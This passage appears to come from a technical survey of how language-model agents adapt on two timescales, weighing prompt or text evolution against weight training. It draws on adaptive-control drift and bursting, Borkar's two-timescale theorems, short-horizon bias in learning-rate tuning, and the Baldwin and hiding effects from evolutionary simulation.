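Fast-Slow Training provides some indirect evidence. In one version, Tiwari and colleagues reused attempts from prompt search as training data if the prompt behind them was still in use. These attempts were up to six weight updates old and made up about 22% of the training data over 300 updates on HoVer-hard. Accuracy stayed within noise of the version without reuse, and each training step took about 30% less time. Data from slightly outdated weights therefore did little harm when the text was current. Neither paper tests data from outdated text, which the stamps exclude.

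### Consolidation: Experience Funnel

A library that only grows becomes harder to search, and its instructions may start to conflict. *Experience Funnel* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to move what the agent has learned from the text into the agent's weights, a process called consolidation.

Each round begins with the text. A model looks for patterns across a batch of trajectories and proposes edits to the agent's instructions, which have to improve results on held-out tasks. If they do, consolidation begins. The agent attempts each training task without any text, with the old text and with the new text. The results determine how much the task counts in training:

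| Old text better than none? | New text better than none? | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Newly useful | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Persistently useful | α |
| Yes | No | Regressive | 0 |
| No | No | Inactive | 0 |

A task that the agent can already solve without text does not count, because the text offers no improvement there to train into the weights. Both categories that count require the new text to help, so the old text affects training only through α. If α is 1, the comparison with the old text has no effect.

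The method then finds the words within each trajectory that depend on the text. For each token t, it measures the difference dₜ between the model's predictions with and without the new text, and gives the token the weight

wₜ = dₜ/(average d over the trajectory)

The agent learns, without the text, to match the predictions of a teacher that can read it, and it also learns from the task's reward. If an instruction makes the agent much more likely to search for a person's full name, training puts a lot of emphasis on the name and little on words that the agent would have written anyway. The new weights replace the old ones only if they pass a validation test without the text.

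Gao and colleagues ran five rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark. The text edits in rounds 1 and 4 passed validation and led to consolidation. Those in rounds 2, 3 and 5 failed, so the system kept its earlier text and weights. The slow loop thus ran twice, once after each accepted edit from the fast loop. Gao and colleagues did not compare this rule with waiting until the text has settled.

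Accuracy without any text rose from 58.1% to 61.3%, and adding the final text raised it to 62.4%. With the initial weights, the final text gave only 60.2%, although an earlier version had given 61.1%. The text became less suitable for the initial weights as it adapted to the new ones, which is again a sign of mismatch.

However, each result comes from a single training run, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. The full method scores 62.4% in the main comparison but 63.6% in a comparison of its components. Consolidation without text evolution scores 62.8% in the component comparison, which is higher than the full method's 62.4% in the main one. The final accuracy without text is 61.3% in one place and 63.0% in another. These discrepancies are about as large as the effects, so the 2.2-point gap between 62.4% and 60.2% is weak evidence.

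The selection rule made a larger difference. After two consolidations, training on both useful categories gave 63.0% without text, compared with 58.9% for training on everything. Training on persistently useful behaviour alone gave 59.9%, while newly useful behaviour alone gave 55.2%, below the untrained model. The gap between these two results is consistent with the idea that the slow loop should learn what has lasted through several versions of the text. But adding newly useful behaviour to the persistent kind improved the result by about three points, so waiting for persistence also discards some useful behaviour.

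A further doubt is that the teacher in the method's equations is the agent itself with the text in its prompt, whereas the experiments used a separate model with 27 billion parameters. With the new text in its prompt, this larger teacher raised the agent's accuracy from 58.1% to 61.2%. Accuracy fell to 57.6% when a teacher of the agent's own size had the new text, and to 56.3% when the larger teacher did not have it. The gain therefore required both the text and a much stronger teacher, so Gao and colleagues have not shown that an agent can consolidate its own text without help from a better model.

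Tiwari and colleagues had more success with a teacher of the same size. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had an evolved prompt. This moved part of the prompt's benefit into the weights, and performance rose above what a prompt alone could achieve, but it levelled off well below ordinary Fast-Slow Training. Text can supply a good training target, but training on the reward still adds something that imitation does not.

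### Updating both channels after every round

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared adapting an agent's text, its weights and both under the same conditions. Their agents worked through 109 tasks in four settings: bugs in one code repository, jobs that use one suite of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one database. The tasks in each setting share a structure that an agent can learn. For each task, the agent made 16 attempts, adapted, made another 16 and adapted again. Only the first 16 attempts at each task counted towards its score, so the score measures what the agent had learned from earlier tasks.

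The text consisted of complete records of past attempts, without summaries. The weights learned through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of its group. Without adaptation, the agent succeeded in 28.8% of attempts, and with weight updates alone in 37.0%. Four rules for choosing which records to keep gave the following success rates, in per cent:

| Records kept | Text alone | Text and weights |
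|---|---|---|
| Most recent, any outcome | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Most recent, successes only | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| Earliest, any outcome | 43.5 | 49.8 |
| Earliest, successes only | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Adapting the text produced most of the improvement, raising success from 28.8% to 49.4% under the best rule. Weight updates raised it further to 51.6%, but this gain is uncertain. Across the five task orders that Mirtaheri and colleagues ran, weight updates changed average success by −0.6, 2.5, 0.4, 6.7 and 2.3 points. The gain is more reliable when the agent keeps its earliest records whatever their outcome, ranging from 4.4 to 9.8 points.

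Short task sequences favour text, because a single record can help with the next task, while the gains from training take time to accumulate. The database setting had 44 tasks, about twice as many as each of the others, and training the weights alone did slightly better there than the best text rule (33.1% against 32.7%). Much longer sequences might favour training more, particularly once the records no longer fit into the context.

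Both channels changed after every round, so combining them can help even when the weights change as often as the text. The weights may still have been the slow channel in the sense of Borkar's theorem, because they took only four small training steps per round, while the text could gain a whole record. The result is therefore not evidence that the two can move at the same speed. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not vary either channel's schedule, so their results can't show whether rarer weight updates would have worked better or worse.

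The rules for keeping records offer partial evidence on whether weight training benefits from a stable context. An agent that keeps its earliest records stops changing its text once the space is full, so its weights can then train under a fixed context. An agent that keeps its most recent records goes on replacing them. If a stable context mattered a great deal, weight updates should help more when the agent keeps its earliest records. When the agent kept records of any outcome, weight updates added 6.3 points with the earliest records and 1.1 with the most recent. When it kept only successes, they added 2.2 points with the earliest and 2.4 with the most recent. Each run also generated its own records, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

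A second training method, SDPO, trains the agent to imitate a copy of itself that also sees either a successful attempt or feedback on the agent's own attempt. Used alone, SDPO lowered success from 28.8% to 27.1%. Combined with text adaptation, it raised success under two of the four rules and lowered it under the other two. These results resemble the failure of the same-size teacher in Experience Funnel, although SDPO took only three training steps per task, while GRPO took eight.

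### What belongs in which channel

The behaviour of these agents suggests that text and weight updates help in different ways. With past records in its context, Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent looked up far less documentation and code, because it could reuse what it already knew about the environment. But it also began to skip checks that depend on the current task, and in the database setting it increasingly submitted queries without running them first. After GRPO updated its weights, the agent still made few repeated lookups but went back to testing its queries. In an app task that involved splitting a bill among roommates, the agent with text alone succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and read back its payment requests in one. With weight updates as well, it succeeded in all 16 and read back its requests in seven.

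MetaClaw's results fit this pattern. A skill was enough to make GPT-5.2 create backup files, a convention that one sentence can fully state. In another task, Kimi-K2.5 had to add a four-field entry to a log, but it left out the "changes" field and used the wrong name for the timestamp. A skill gave it the right timestamp format, but it still omitted "changes" until training made its work more reliable.

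These cases suggest how to choose which component to change after a failure. If the agent lacked a fact or a rule, the text is the natural place to add it, since a developer can read the text and correct it when the environment changes. If the agent had the instruction but repeatedly failed to follow it, more text is unlikely to help, and training is more likely to. If the agent followed the instruction but a parser lost the answer, the code needs fixing.

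The boundary depends on the model as well as the task. On the mathematics problems in Fast-Slow Training, where the model followed instructions poorly, nearly all of the improvement from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights. On HoVer-hard, text and weights contributed about equally. Kim and colleagues' WHALE (2026) alternates between searching for better code around the model and training its weights. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, WHALE shows that which channel limits performance varies by domain. They also cite an experiment in which weight updates beat text on an adversarial instruction-following task, the opposite of their own result.

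Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, leave the choice of channel to a language model. After each run, this model reads the full record and decides whether to rewrite the agent's harness (its prompts, tools and control logic) or train its weights. In principle it can switch back and forth. In all three reported tasks, it edited the harness until progress stalled and then moved to the weights, much as *PACE* moves from prompts to code. The scores were as follows, with higher values better in each row:

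| Task | Initial agent | Harness edits | Harness edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a graphics-processor program | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-expression data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The GPU score is 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds, so training cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that harness edits change how an agent searches and acts, while training gives it domain knowledge that no harness could supply.

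Their evidence for the second half of this is thin. In the gene-expression task, the decisive change after training was a two-line step that rounds the results to non-negative whole numbers. The harness could have held those two lines, and anyone could have added them, but the harness search had failed to find them. In the classification task, training rewarded the model for writing better classification programs, and it scored those programs on the same test questions that produced the reported 70.1%. Part of that gain may therefore come from fitting the test.

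Hebbar and colleagues also did not try continuing the harness search with as much computation as weight training used, or training the weights from the start. Either comparison would help show whether the harness had reached its limit when the system switched to training the weights.

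## When the fast loop does not settle

Running the two loops at different speeds protects them only if the fast loop settles into a single response to each structure and the evidence supports one best structure that does not change. If either condition fails, the system can appear to work well for a long time and then break down suddenly, even when every measurement is accurate.

### Several settled responses

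Take a fast variable that follows

dx/dt = y + x − x³

and let y rise very slowly from zero. With y held at 0, x can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The middle point is unstable because any small deviation from it grows, while the outer two attract x from both sides. Suppose x starts at −1. As y rises, this lower resting point moves up gradually, to −0.79 at y = 0.3 and −0.63 at y = 0.38. At y = 0.385 it meets the unstable point near x = −0.58, and both disappear. The only resting point left is at 1.15, so x jumps there although y has hardly moved.

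When y returns to 0, x follows the upper resting point down to 1 instead of returning to −1. It jumps back, from 0.58 to −1.15, only when y falls below −0.385. Between the two thresholds, the state of x depends on its history as well as on y, which is called hysteresis. To undo the effect of raising y from 0 to 0.4, someone must either lower y below −0.385 before returning it to 0 or reset x as well as y. Similarly, an agent that rolls back its control logic should also restore the prompt saved with it, because a search that starts from the newer prompt may never reach the old one.

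Borkar's 1997 theorem assumes a single settled response, but the example has two, and each ends in a jump. Slowing y down does not make the system settle. Suppose the slow loop follows dy/dt = −εx. While x is negative, y rises until x jumps up, and then y falls until x jumps down again. When ε is small, a full cycle takes about 1.6/ε, so running the slow loop at a tenth of the speed makes each cycle about ten times as long but does not end the cycling.

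As a jump approaches, x recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Its recovery rate is 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at y = 0 to 0.86 at y = 0.3 and 0.19 at y = 0.38. Under steady random noise, the variance of x is inversely proportional to this rate, so x fluctuates about three times as widely at y = 0.38 as at y = 0. An observer who records only averages would miss this change. Noise can also trigger the jump early, because the push needed to carry x past the unstable point shrinks from 1 at y = 0 to 0.11 at y = 0.38.

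### What can still be guaranteed

In 2024, Borkar extended the analysis to fast processes that have several resting points or never converge. The extension replaces the settled response x\*(y) with an invariant distribution, which gives the share of time x spends at each value and does not change under the fast equation while y is frozen. If x cycles forever, the distribution gives the share of time spent in each part of the cycle. In the example with y = 0, x could stay at −1, 0 or 1. Each of these resting points gives an invariant distribution, and so does any mixture of them.

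Borkar proves that the long-run behaviour of the fast variable x approaches some invariant distribution for the current y. The slow variable y then moves in the average direction under this distribution. Several distributions may be possible, so the reduced equation becomes a differential inclusion, which allows a range of directions at each value of y. In the long run, y follows a path that the inclusion allows, within a set where any two points can be linked by long stretches of allowed motion and arbitrarily small jumps.

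This can be a weak guarantee. When dy/dt = −εx, the mixtures at any y between −0.385 and 0.385 allow y to rise, fall or stand still. Outside that range there is only one resting point, and it pushes y back toward the range. If the cubic term is flattened far from zero to meet the Lipschitz condition, the theorem therefore guarantees that y ends up between −0.385 and 0.385. It does not determine whether or where y stops, or whether it cycles.

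Borkar leaves open which distribution the process will select. In stochastic approximation, the noise shrinks with the steps, too quickly to apply the usual argument that noise favours the most stable resting point, as it does in some physical systems. The theorem still assumes that both variables stay bounded. For a single process, Karmakar gives a lower bound on the probability of converging to a particular attractor once the process is in its basin of attraction late in the run. By then the steps are small, so the process has little chance of leaving.

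### Parameter drift in adaptive control

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs a machine or process, which engineers call the plant. Feedback through the plant is fast, while the parameters change slowly. By 1980, engineers had proved several such controllers stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew a good deal about the plant's structure. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated plants with fast internal motions that the designer's model left out.

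Their simplest controller sends the plant the input u = pr − qz, where r is the reference (the desired output), z is the measured output, and the two parameters are the reference gain p and the feedback gain q. The designer believes that the plant follows dz/dt = −z + 2u. In that model, if r is constant, the output settles at 2pr/(1 + 2q), which equals r whenever p = q + ½. The pairs q = 1, p = 1.5 and q = 10, p = 10.5 therefore give the same steady output. Karl Åström explained in a commentary published with the paper that a constant reference can determine only one parameter, so two parameters may end up anywhere on a curve.

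The actual plant has two more modes, both well damped. When they are included, a standard stability test shows the loop is stable only while q is below about 17. The line p = q + ½ continues past that limit, and the limit can't be detected from the steady output.

A persistent disturbance pushes the parameters along the line. The controller adjusts them in proportion to the error e, the difference between the measured output and the output it should have:

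dp/dt = −er

dq/dt = ez

With a constant reference, p stops moving only if e averages zero. But if the disturbance adds the same oscillation of amplitude A to both e and z, their product averages A²/2 even when e averages zero, so q keeps rising. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes this as integrator wind-up, because the rule keeps summing a small bias that never cancels.

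In one simulation, the reference was 2 and the disturbance was 0.5 sin 8t. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation while q drifted for several hundred units of time, and then the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3 with a reference of zero had the same result. In that case e = z = 3/(1 + 2q), so dq/dt = 9/(1 + 2q)², and q takes about 800 units of time to reach 17. Reducing the disturbance only postpones the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so reducing that disturbance to a tenth makes the time a hundred times longer.

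They also found that the system failed more quickly when the reference signal contained an oscillation at 16.1 radians per unit of time. At that frequency, the plant's response lags half a cycle behind its input, so a correction reinforces the error. The system became unstable within 20 units of time, while a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per unit of time did not make it unstable.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues had concluded in a 1983 report of the same title that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. In the published version, they softened this conclusion and accepted the algorithms where a known stable backup controller or some other safeguard was available.

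Drift breaks the assumption that the reduced equation has a single resting point that attracts y. Without a disturbance, the equation has a line of resting points, and with a disturbance it may have none. Once q passes 17, the fast loop also loses its settled response. The tracking error shows little sign of this beforehand, so an observer would have to watch the parameters, which keep moving in one direction while performance stays the same.

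### Bursting

Drift can also cause bursting, in which the output repeatedly swings widely for a short time and then calms down. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used algorithms could behave this way. In Espana and Praly's (1993) summary of the explanation, bursts under random disturbances occur because the reference signals carry too little information. The parameters wander until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting swings carry the missing information, so the adjustment rule can correct the parameters. The output then calms down, the information disappears again, and the drift resumes.

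In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) proved that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause large bursts in a wide class of algorithms. An example with one parameter illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the true output is 1 times the input, and the input stays at 0.01 for a long time. A disturbance of 0.03 raises the output to 0.04, so the parameter estimate converges to 4, which fits the data exactly. If the input then rises to 1, the predicted output is wrong by 3, a hundred times the disturbance. With half the disturbance and half the initial input, the error would still be 3. The possible size of a burst depends on how far the parameter estimate can drift and how large the input becomes, not on the size of the disturbance.

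Tsakalis simulated a control loop with a disturbance that opposed the output and could not exceed 0.5. For 85 time units, while the reference was small, the disturbance kept the loop stable, and the controller learned a feedback setting that would have been unstable without it. When the disturbance disappeared and the reference increased, the output burst. Ashby's homeostat had a similar weakness when it adapted its connections to a glass fibre that the operator later removed.

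### The remedies and their costs

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is smaller than a chosen threshold. If the threshold exceeds the largest disturbance, noise alone cannot move the parameters. The margin δ that new code must clear in *PACE* has a similar purpose. But a dead zone also stops the controller from correcting real errors below the threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, a threshold of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts but made average tracking worse, and the error peaked near 2 when the reference was large.

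Another remedy is to keep the parameters within fixed bounds. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that this keeps every signal bounded, whatever the reference signal, for a class of plants that includes the counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues. But the designer must know suitable bounds in advance, and bounded signals can still burst. In Tsakalis's simulation, the bounds were wide enough to include unstable settings, and the parameters drifted to one of them. Tsakalis reduced the bursts by narrowing the bounds as evidence accumulated. After an initial burst, the remaining bursts were small and average tracking was good, but the method required a reliable limit on the disturbance and a plant that did not change.

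Leakage pulls each parameter continuously towards a chosen value, often zero. If a disturbance pushes q up at rate c, the rule dq/dt = c − σq brings it to rest at c/σ. In a simulation in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), an adaptive controller regulated its plant well under a persistent disturbance, but its parameters grew without bound until the designers added leakage. The cost is a bias that remains when there is no disturbance. If the data pull q towards the correct value q\* at rate m, then

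dq/dt = m(q\* − q) − σq

and q settles at q\*m/(m + σ). With σ equal to m, it stops halfway. Less informative data mean a smaller m and a larger bias. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that the remaining error depends on the unknown true parameter, so a designer cannot calculate it in advance.

Finally, the designer can supply more informative inputs, for example by adding a slow oscillation to the reference. An oscillation determines two parameters, so the line of resting points shrinks to one point. For one class of systems, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* states that the level of excitation (how informative the inputs are) must exceed a constant times the largest disturbance. The oscillation must also be slow enough not to excite the dynamics the designer left out. Adding it addresses the cause of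 the drift but deliberately disturbs the plant. If that is unacceptable, Åström suggests monitoring the excitation and switching adaptation off when it is too low. An agent's developer could similarly supply informative inputs by regularly testing the agent on kinds of tasks its users seldom bring.

### What averaging theory repaired

The early stability proofs required the plant's response to lag less than a quarter of a cycle behind its input at every frequency. Small unmodelled delays are enough to break this condition. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, replace it with a condition on the frequencies that are actually present. If the parameters move slowly enough, one can average their equation over a full period of the fast signals. For one parameter, the averaged equation is stable if

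Σ aₖ² Re H(iωₖ) > 0

where aₖ is the input's amplitude at frequency ωₖ and H describes the plant's response. The real part, Re H, is positive where the response lags by less than a quarter of a cycle and negative where it lags by between a quarter and three quarters. Frequencies of the first kind reduce the parameter error, and those of the second kind increase it.

With the initial settings of Rohrs and colleagues, Re H is about 0.84 at 1 radian per unit of time and −0.17 at 8 radians. Suppose a controller with these values adapts one parameter, and its input has amplitude 1 at the lower frequency and A at the higher one. Slow adaptation is then stable if 0.84 exceeds 0.17A², that is, if A is below about 2.2. A filter that halves the signal at the higher frequency would double this limit.

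This criterion gave designers a condition that real plants can meet and a way to improve stability by filtering. It also shows that slow adaptation does not guarantee stability, because if the sum is negative, the parameters drift away at every sufficiently low adaptation speed, even when the inputs are rich in information. The averaged equation corresponds to the reduced equation in Borkar's theorem, and it has to be stable whatever the timescale ratio. An engineer who knows H roughly can check for likely instability in advance by seeing whether the input's energy is moving to frequencies where Re H is negative.

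Kokotovic and colleagues assume that the plant is stable when the parameters are held fixed and that the inputs are informative. They also assume that the signals driving the adaptation stay bounded and do not depend on the parameters. In adaptive control, these last two conditions hold only near the intended operating state. The criterion therefore does not rule out the drift under a constant reference, and it cannot be used to predict what happens once the parameters have moved far away.

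### An environment that changes too quickly

Borkar's theorem also assumes that the functions h and g, which give the directions of the two loops, stay the same throughout. In a changing environment the best structure moves, and the slow loop follows it at a distance. Let θ be the best structure and suppose that y moves towards it at rate s:

dy/dt = s(θ − y)

If the best structure θ moves at a constant speed v, the gap between it and the current structure settles at v/s, where s is the rate at which the slow loop closes the gap. θ covers that distance in time 1/s, so the current structure is always the one that was best 1/s ago. For example, if an agent's prompts adapt within an hour but its control logic takes 30 days to respond, the prompts can follow an environment that changes every week, but the control logic will always suit conditions from a month earlier.

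Changing structure on a regular schedule can be worse than never changing it. Suppose the environment alternates weekly between two states, each with its own best structure, and at the end of each week the agent switches to the structure that would have worked best that week. The agent will always have the wrong structure, while an agent that never switched would have the right one half the time.

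The shrinking steps that guarantee convergence in a fixed environment make the lag grow. With b(k) = 1/k, the slow variable is a running mean, so if the target moves by 0.001 at every step, it lags by about 0.5 after 1,000 steps and by 5 after 10,000. A constant step b keeps the lag at v/b, where v is now the movement per step, but it also lets in noise with a variance of roughly bσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of one measurement. The mean squared error is therefore about

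v²/b² + bσ²/2

which is smallest when b = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). For v = 0.001 and σ = 1, the best step is about 0.016, and the typical error is 0.11. With b = 0.001 the typical error rises to 1, and with b = 0.1 it is 0.22. No choice of step removes the error completely, because a loop that responds faster to the environment also responds more to noise.

The fast loop can hide the lag for some time. If a company's rules have changed but the agent's code still reflects the old ones, prompt edits may make up for part of the mismatch, so the score falls only slightly. One sign of the lag is that the prompt accumulates exceptions that all correct for the same outdated assumption. Another is that the structure does better on last month's tasks than on this month's, although the two sets are equally difficult.

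A slow loop cannot follow changes that leave no trace in its data, even if it is quick enough on average. Tsakalis considers a parameter that drifts while the input is close to zero. The estimation error stays small because there is almost nothing to predict, then grows suddenly when the input returns. A dead zone gives no useful worst-case guarantee here, however slowly the parameter drifts, because the parameter can cross its whole possible range during a long enough quiet period. The quiet period is the only advance sign, so the time since the last informative input is worth recording along with the error.

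## When the fast loop misleads the slow one

The slow loop can select the wrong structure even if the fast loop settles quickly and the environment stays the same. Its selection is based on results that depend partly on the fast loop, and these can easily be misleading.

### Leaving out the fast loop's response

Suppose that x settles at x\*(y) = 2y, and the slow loop tries to minimise

F(x, y) = (x − 4)² + y²

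If the slow loop treats x as fixed, only the second term of the loss depends on y, so the loop moves y to 0. The fast loop then moves x to 0, and the loss is 16. If the slow loop accounts for how x responds to y, it substitutes 2y for x and minimises 5y² − 16y + 16. The minimum is at y = 1.6, where x and the loss are both 3.2.

The two calculations differ by one term in the derivative:

dF/dy = ∂F/∂y + (∂F/∂x)(dx\*/dy)

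The term ∂F/∂y is the effect of changing y while x stays still, and the product is the effect that y has through x. Together they make up the total derivative. At y = 0 the direct effect is zero, but the effect through x is −8 × 2 = −16, so raising y would reduce the loss steeply. Bilevel methods such as ALSET include this term. If the fast loop minimises a function G, they can obtain the response from G's second derivatives:

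dx\*/dy = −(∂²G/∂x∂y)/(∂²G/∂x²)

With G = ½(x − 2y)², this gives −(−2)/1 = 2.

If both loops minimise the same function, ∂F/∂x is zero once x has settled, and the missing term disappears. The slow loop can then ignore x's response if it takes small steps, but not if it jumps. Suppose both loops minimise (x − 2y)² + (y − 3)², starting from x = y = 0, where the loss is 9. The best structure is y = 3, which has a loss of zero once x has moved to 6. But if the slow loop tests y = 3 while x is still at 0, it measures a loss of 36 and rejects the change, as it does any jump beyond y = 1.2. An agent that tests new code with its old prompt can make the same mistake, even though its prompt search and code edits optimise the same score.

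### Judging too early

A slow loop can estimate the response by following the fast loop for a few steps. In the first example, suppose that x closes a tenth of its gap at each step. Five steps after a small change in y, x has moved by only 0.82 times that change, whereas it would move by 2 times the change once settled. A slow loop that uses 0.82 for the response stops at y = 1.24, where the settled loss is 3.8 instead of the 3.2 it would reach with the correct response.

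With noise, a short view can do much more damage. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied methods that tune a neural network's learning rate, the size of its training steps. The weights are the fast variable and the learning rate α is the slow one. To find the total derivative, the method tracks how the weights would change with α:

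u(t) = u(t−1) − g(t) − αH(t)u(t−1)

Here u is the derivative of the weights with respect to α, g is the gradient of the loss, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each adjustment of α requires a new stretch of training, and tuning can take thousands of adjustments. Researchers had therefore judged learning rates on stretches of perhaps 100 steps and hoped the results would carry over to full runs.

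Lowering the learning rate early can reduce the loss at first but leave it higher at the end of training than lowering it late. Suppose a loss has one steep direction, where curvature and noise variance are both 1, and one shallow direction, with curvature 0.01 and no noise. The steep coordinate has already settled into fluctuations of variance 1, and the shallow one starts 10 units from its target, so each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss. After ten steps, the expected loss is 0.91 with a learning rate of 1 and 0.57 with a rate of 0.1. The lower rate has reduced the fluctuations in the steep direction but made almost no progress in the shallow one. After 520 steps at 0.1, the expected loss is still 0.20, while a run that keeps the rate at 1 for 500 steps and then lowers it to 0.1 for 20 ends at 0.03.

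Wu and colleagues found the same effect, which they call short-horizon bias, in a problem with 1,000 dimensions. A schedule that minimised the loss after 250 steps ended at a loss of 4.25, while one that minimised the loss at each next step ended at 63.86, worse than the best fixed setting (42.19). The bias occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. Choosing the best next step was also best in the long run when there was no noise, or when all directions had equal curvature and noise.

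Wu and colleagues also tuned a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 training steps, the schedule chosen for its results at 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule chosen for the full run. The schedules differed less in classification error. When they removed the noise by reusing one batch of data for each short look ahead, the method chose learning rates that were too high instead of too low, and training became unstable.

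They suggested reducing the causes instead, by rescaling the directions to make their curvatures more equal or by using larger batches. Stochastic meta-descent, a method from 1999, carried u forward through the whole run to take longer-term effects into account without restarting the training, but its approximations introduced new errors.

These experiments concern learning rates, and the size of their effects may not carry over to agents. But agent designers also choose the horizon over which to evaluate a change. *PACE* and *MetaSkill-Evolve* both evaluate changes by gains that appear quickly, so they undervalue changes whose larger gains come several revisions later.

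### How learning can guide structural change

Waiting longer does not help if the fast loop makes different structures look alike. Biologists and computer scientists have studied this problem with evolution as the slow loop and learning as the fast one. Organisms do not pass on what they learn during their lifetimes, but learning can still affect evolution by changing which organisms reproduce. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the Baldwin effect.

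Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements is useful. Each connection has a gene with three forms: 1 sets the connection correctly, 0 sets it incorrectly, and ? leaves it to learning. The organism learns by trying random settings of its ? connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops when it finds the good network.

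Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give the formula that decides how likely each of the 1,000 organisms is to become a parent:

fitness = 1 + 19(1,000 − g)/1,000

where g is the number of trials the organism needed. An organism that never finds the network has a fitness of 1, and one born with it has a fitness of 20. If no gene has form 0, the expected fitness depends on how many connections are left to learning:

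| Connections left to learning | Combinations to search | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 11.7 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Without learning, every organism except a perfect one has a fitness of 1, so selection cannot favor one organism over another until a perfect one appears. With learning, each gene that changes from ? to 1 raises expected fitness, so evolution can approach the good network gradually.

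At the start, half the genes had form ?, a quarter had form 0 and a quarter had form 1, so only about three organisms in 1,000 would have no wrong genes. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that in the simulation form 0 had nevertheless disappeared after about 20 generations. About 55% of genes then had form 1 and 45% still had form ?, and these shares changed little after that.

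Hinton and Nowlan explain the remaining ? genes by weak selection, since a few trials are enough to learn the last few connections. The table supports this for the last five, where replacing learning with correct genes adds only 3% to fitness. But 45% of the 20 genes, or nine, remained ?, and going from nine learned connections to eight raises fitness by about 30%. The lack of mutation in the simulation probably also contributed, because once every organism has form ? at some position, form 1 cannot come back there.

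Hinton and Nowlan also reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning, and argued that mating would break up the good combination faster than it could spread. Santos and colleagues show that this argument is wrong. A perfect organism mates about 20 times, and each mating with a random partner passes on the complete combination with a probability of about 1/19, so it has slightly more than one perfect offspring on average. In 14 of their 100 runs without learning, which started with half of all genes correct, the good network took over the population within 150 generations, so learning helps but is not essential.

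### How learning can hide a defect

Learning can also reduce the pressure to improve. If weak organisms can learn to do nearly as well as strong ones, selection barely favors the strong ones. Giles Mayley named this the hiding effect in 1997.

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, derive a condition that separates guiding from hiding. Let f(x) be the fitness of genotype x without learning and F(x) its fitness with learning, where a higher x is innately better. They define the gain function

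g(x) = F(x)/f(x)

Learning speeds evolution where g rises with x and slows it where g falls. If two organisms have innate fitnesses of 1 and 2 and learning adds 1 to each, the fitter organism's advantage falls from a factor of 2 to 1.5, so selection weakens even though both gained equally. If learning instead adds 1 to the less fit organism and 4 to the fitter one, the factor rises to 3. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, all imperfect organisms had the same innate fitness, so any difference in their ability to learn could only increase selection pressure.

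The condition uses ratios because it assumes organisms reproduce in proportion to their fitness, but an agent's acceptance test usually uses differences. Suppose the old code scores 60% and the new code 70% with a rough prompt. After prompt search, they score 84% and 85%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, so a test that requires a two-point gain would now reject the better code.

That decision is right if the tuned prompt fixes the old code's weakness at no cost. Often it does so with a long list of exceptions, which adds tokens to every call and may fail on cases that the list does not cover. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, shows how such costs restore the pressure for structural improvement. Let I be an organism's innate behaviour and J the behaviour it learns. Then

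fitness = f(J) − C(I, J)

where f(J) is the fitness of an organism born with behaviour J, and C is the cost of learning it. Once the whole population can learn J, f(J) is the same for everyone, and only the cost still favours organisms that are born closer to J. The cost includes energy, time spent performing poorly and damage from mistakes. An experimenter who scores organisms only after they have finished learning leaves all of this out, and so removes the pressure.

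Mayley's second condition, which he calls neighbourhood correlation, is that similar behaviours must come from similar genotypes. Otherwise a small change in learned behaviour may require a large genetic change, with no useful intermediate steps. An agent can face the same obstacle when one extra sentence in a prompt produces behaviour that its code could provide only after many coordinated edits.

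The amount of learning matters as well. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks to recognise patterns. Evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slow with none or too much. For a fixed total of training, it was faster still when members of the same generation received different amounts. A developer could copy this by testing each version of the code after several different amounts of prompt search, because a defect that many rounds of search would hide may be visible after two.

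### Making errors permanent

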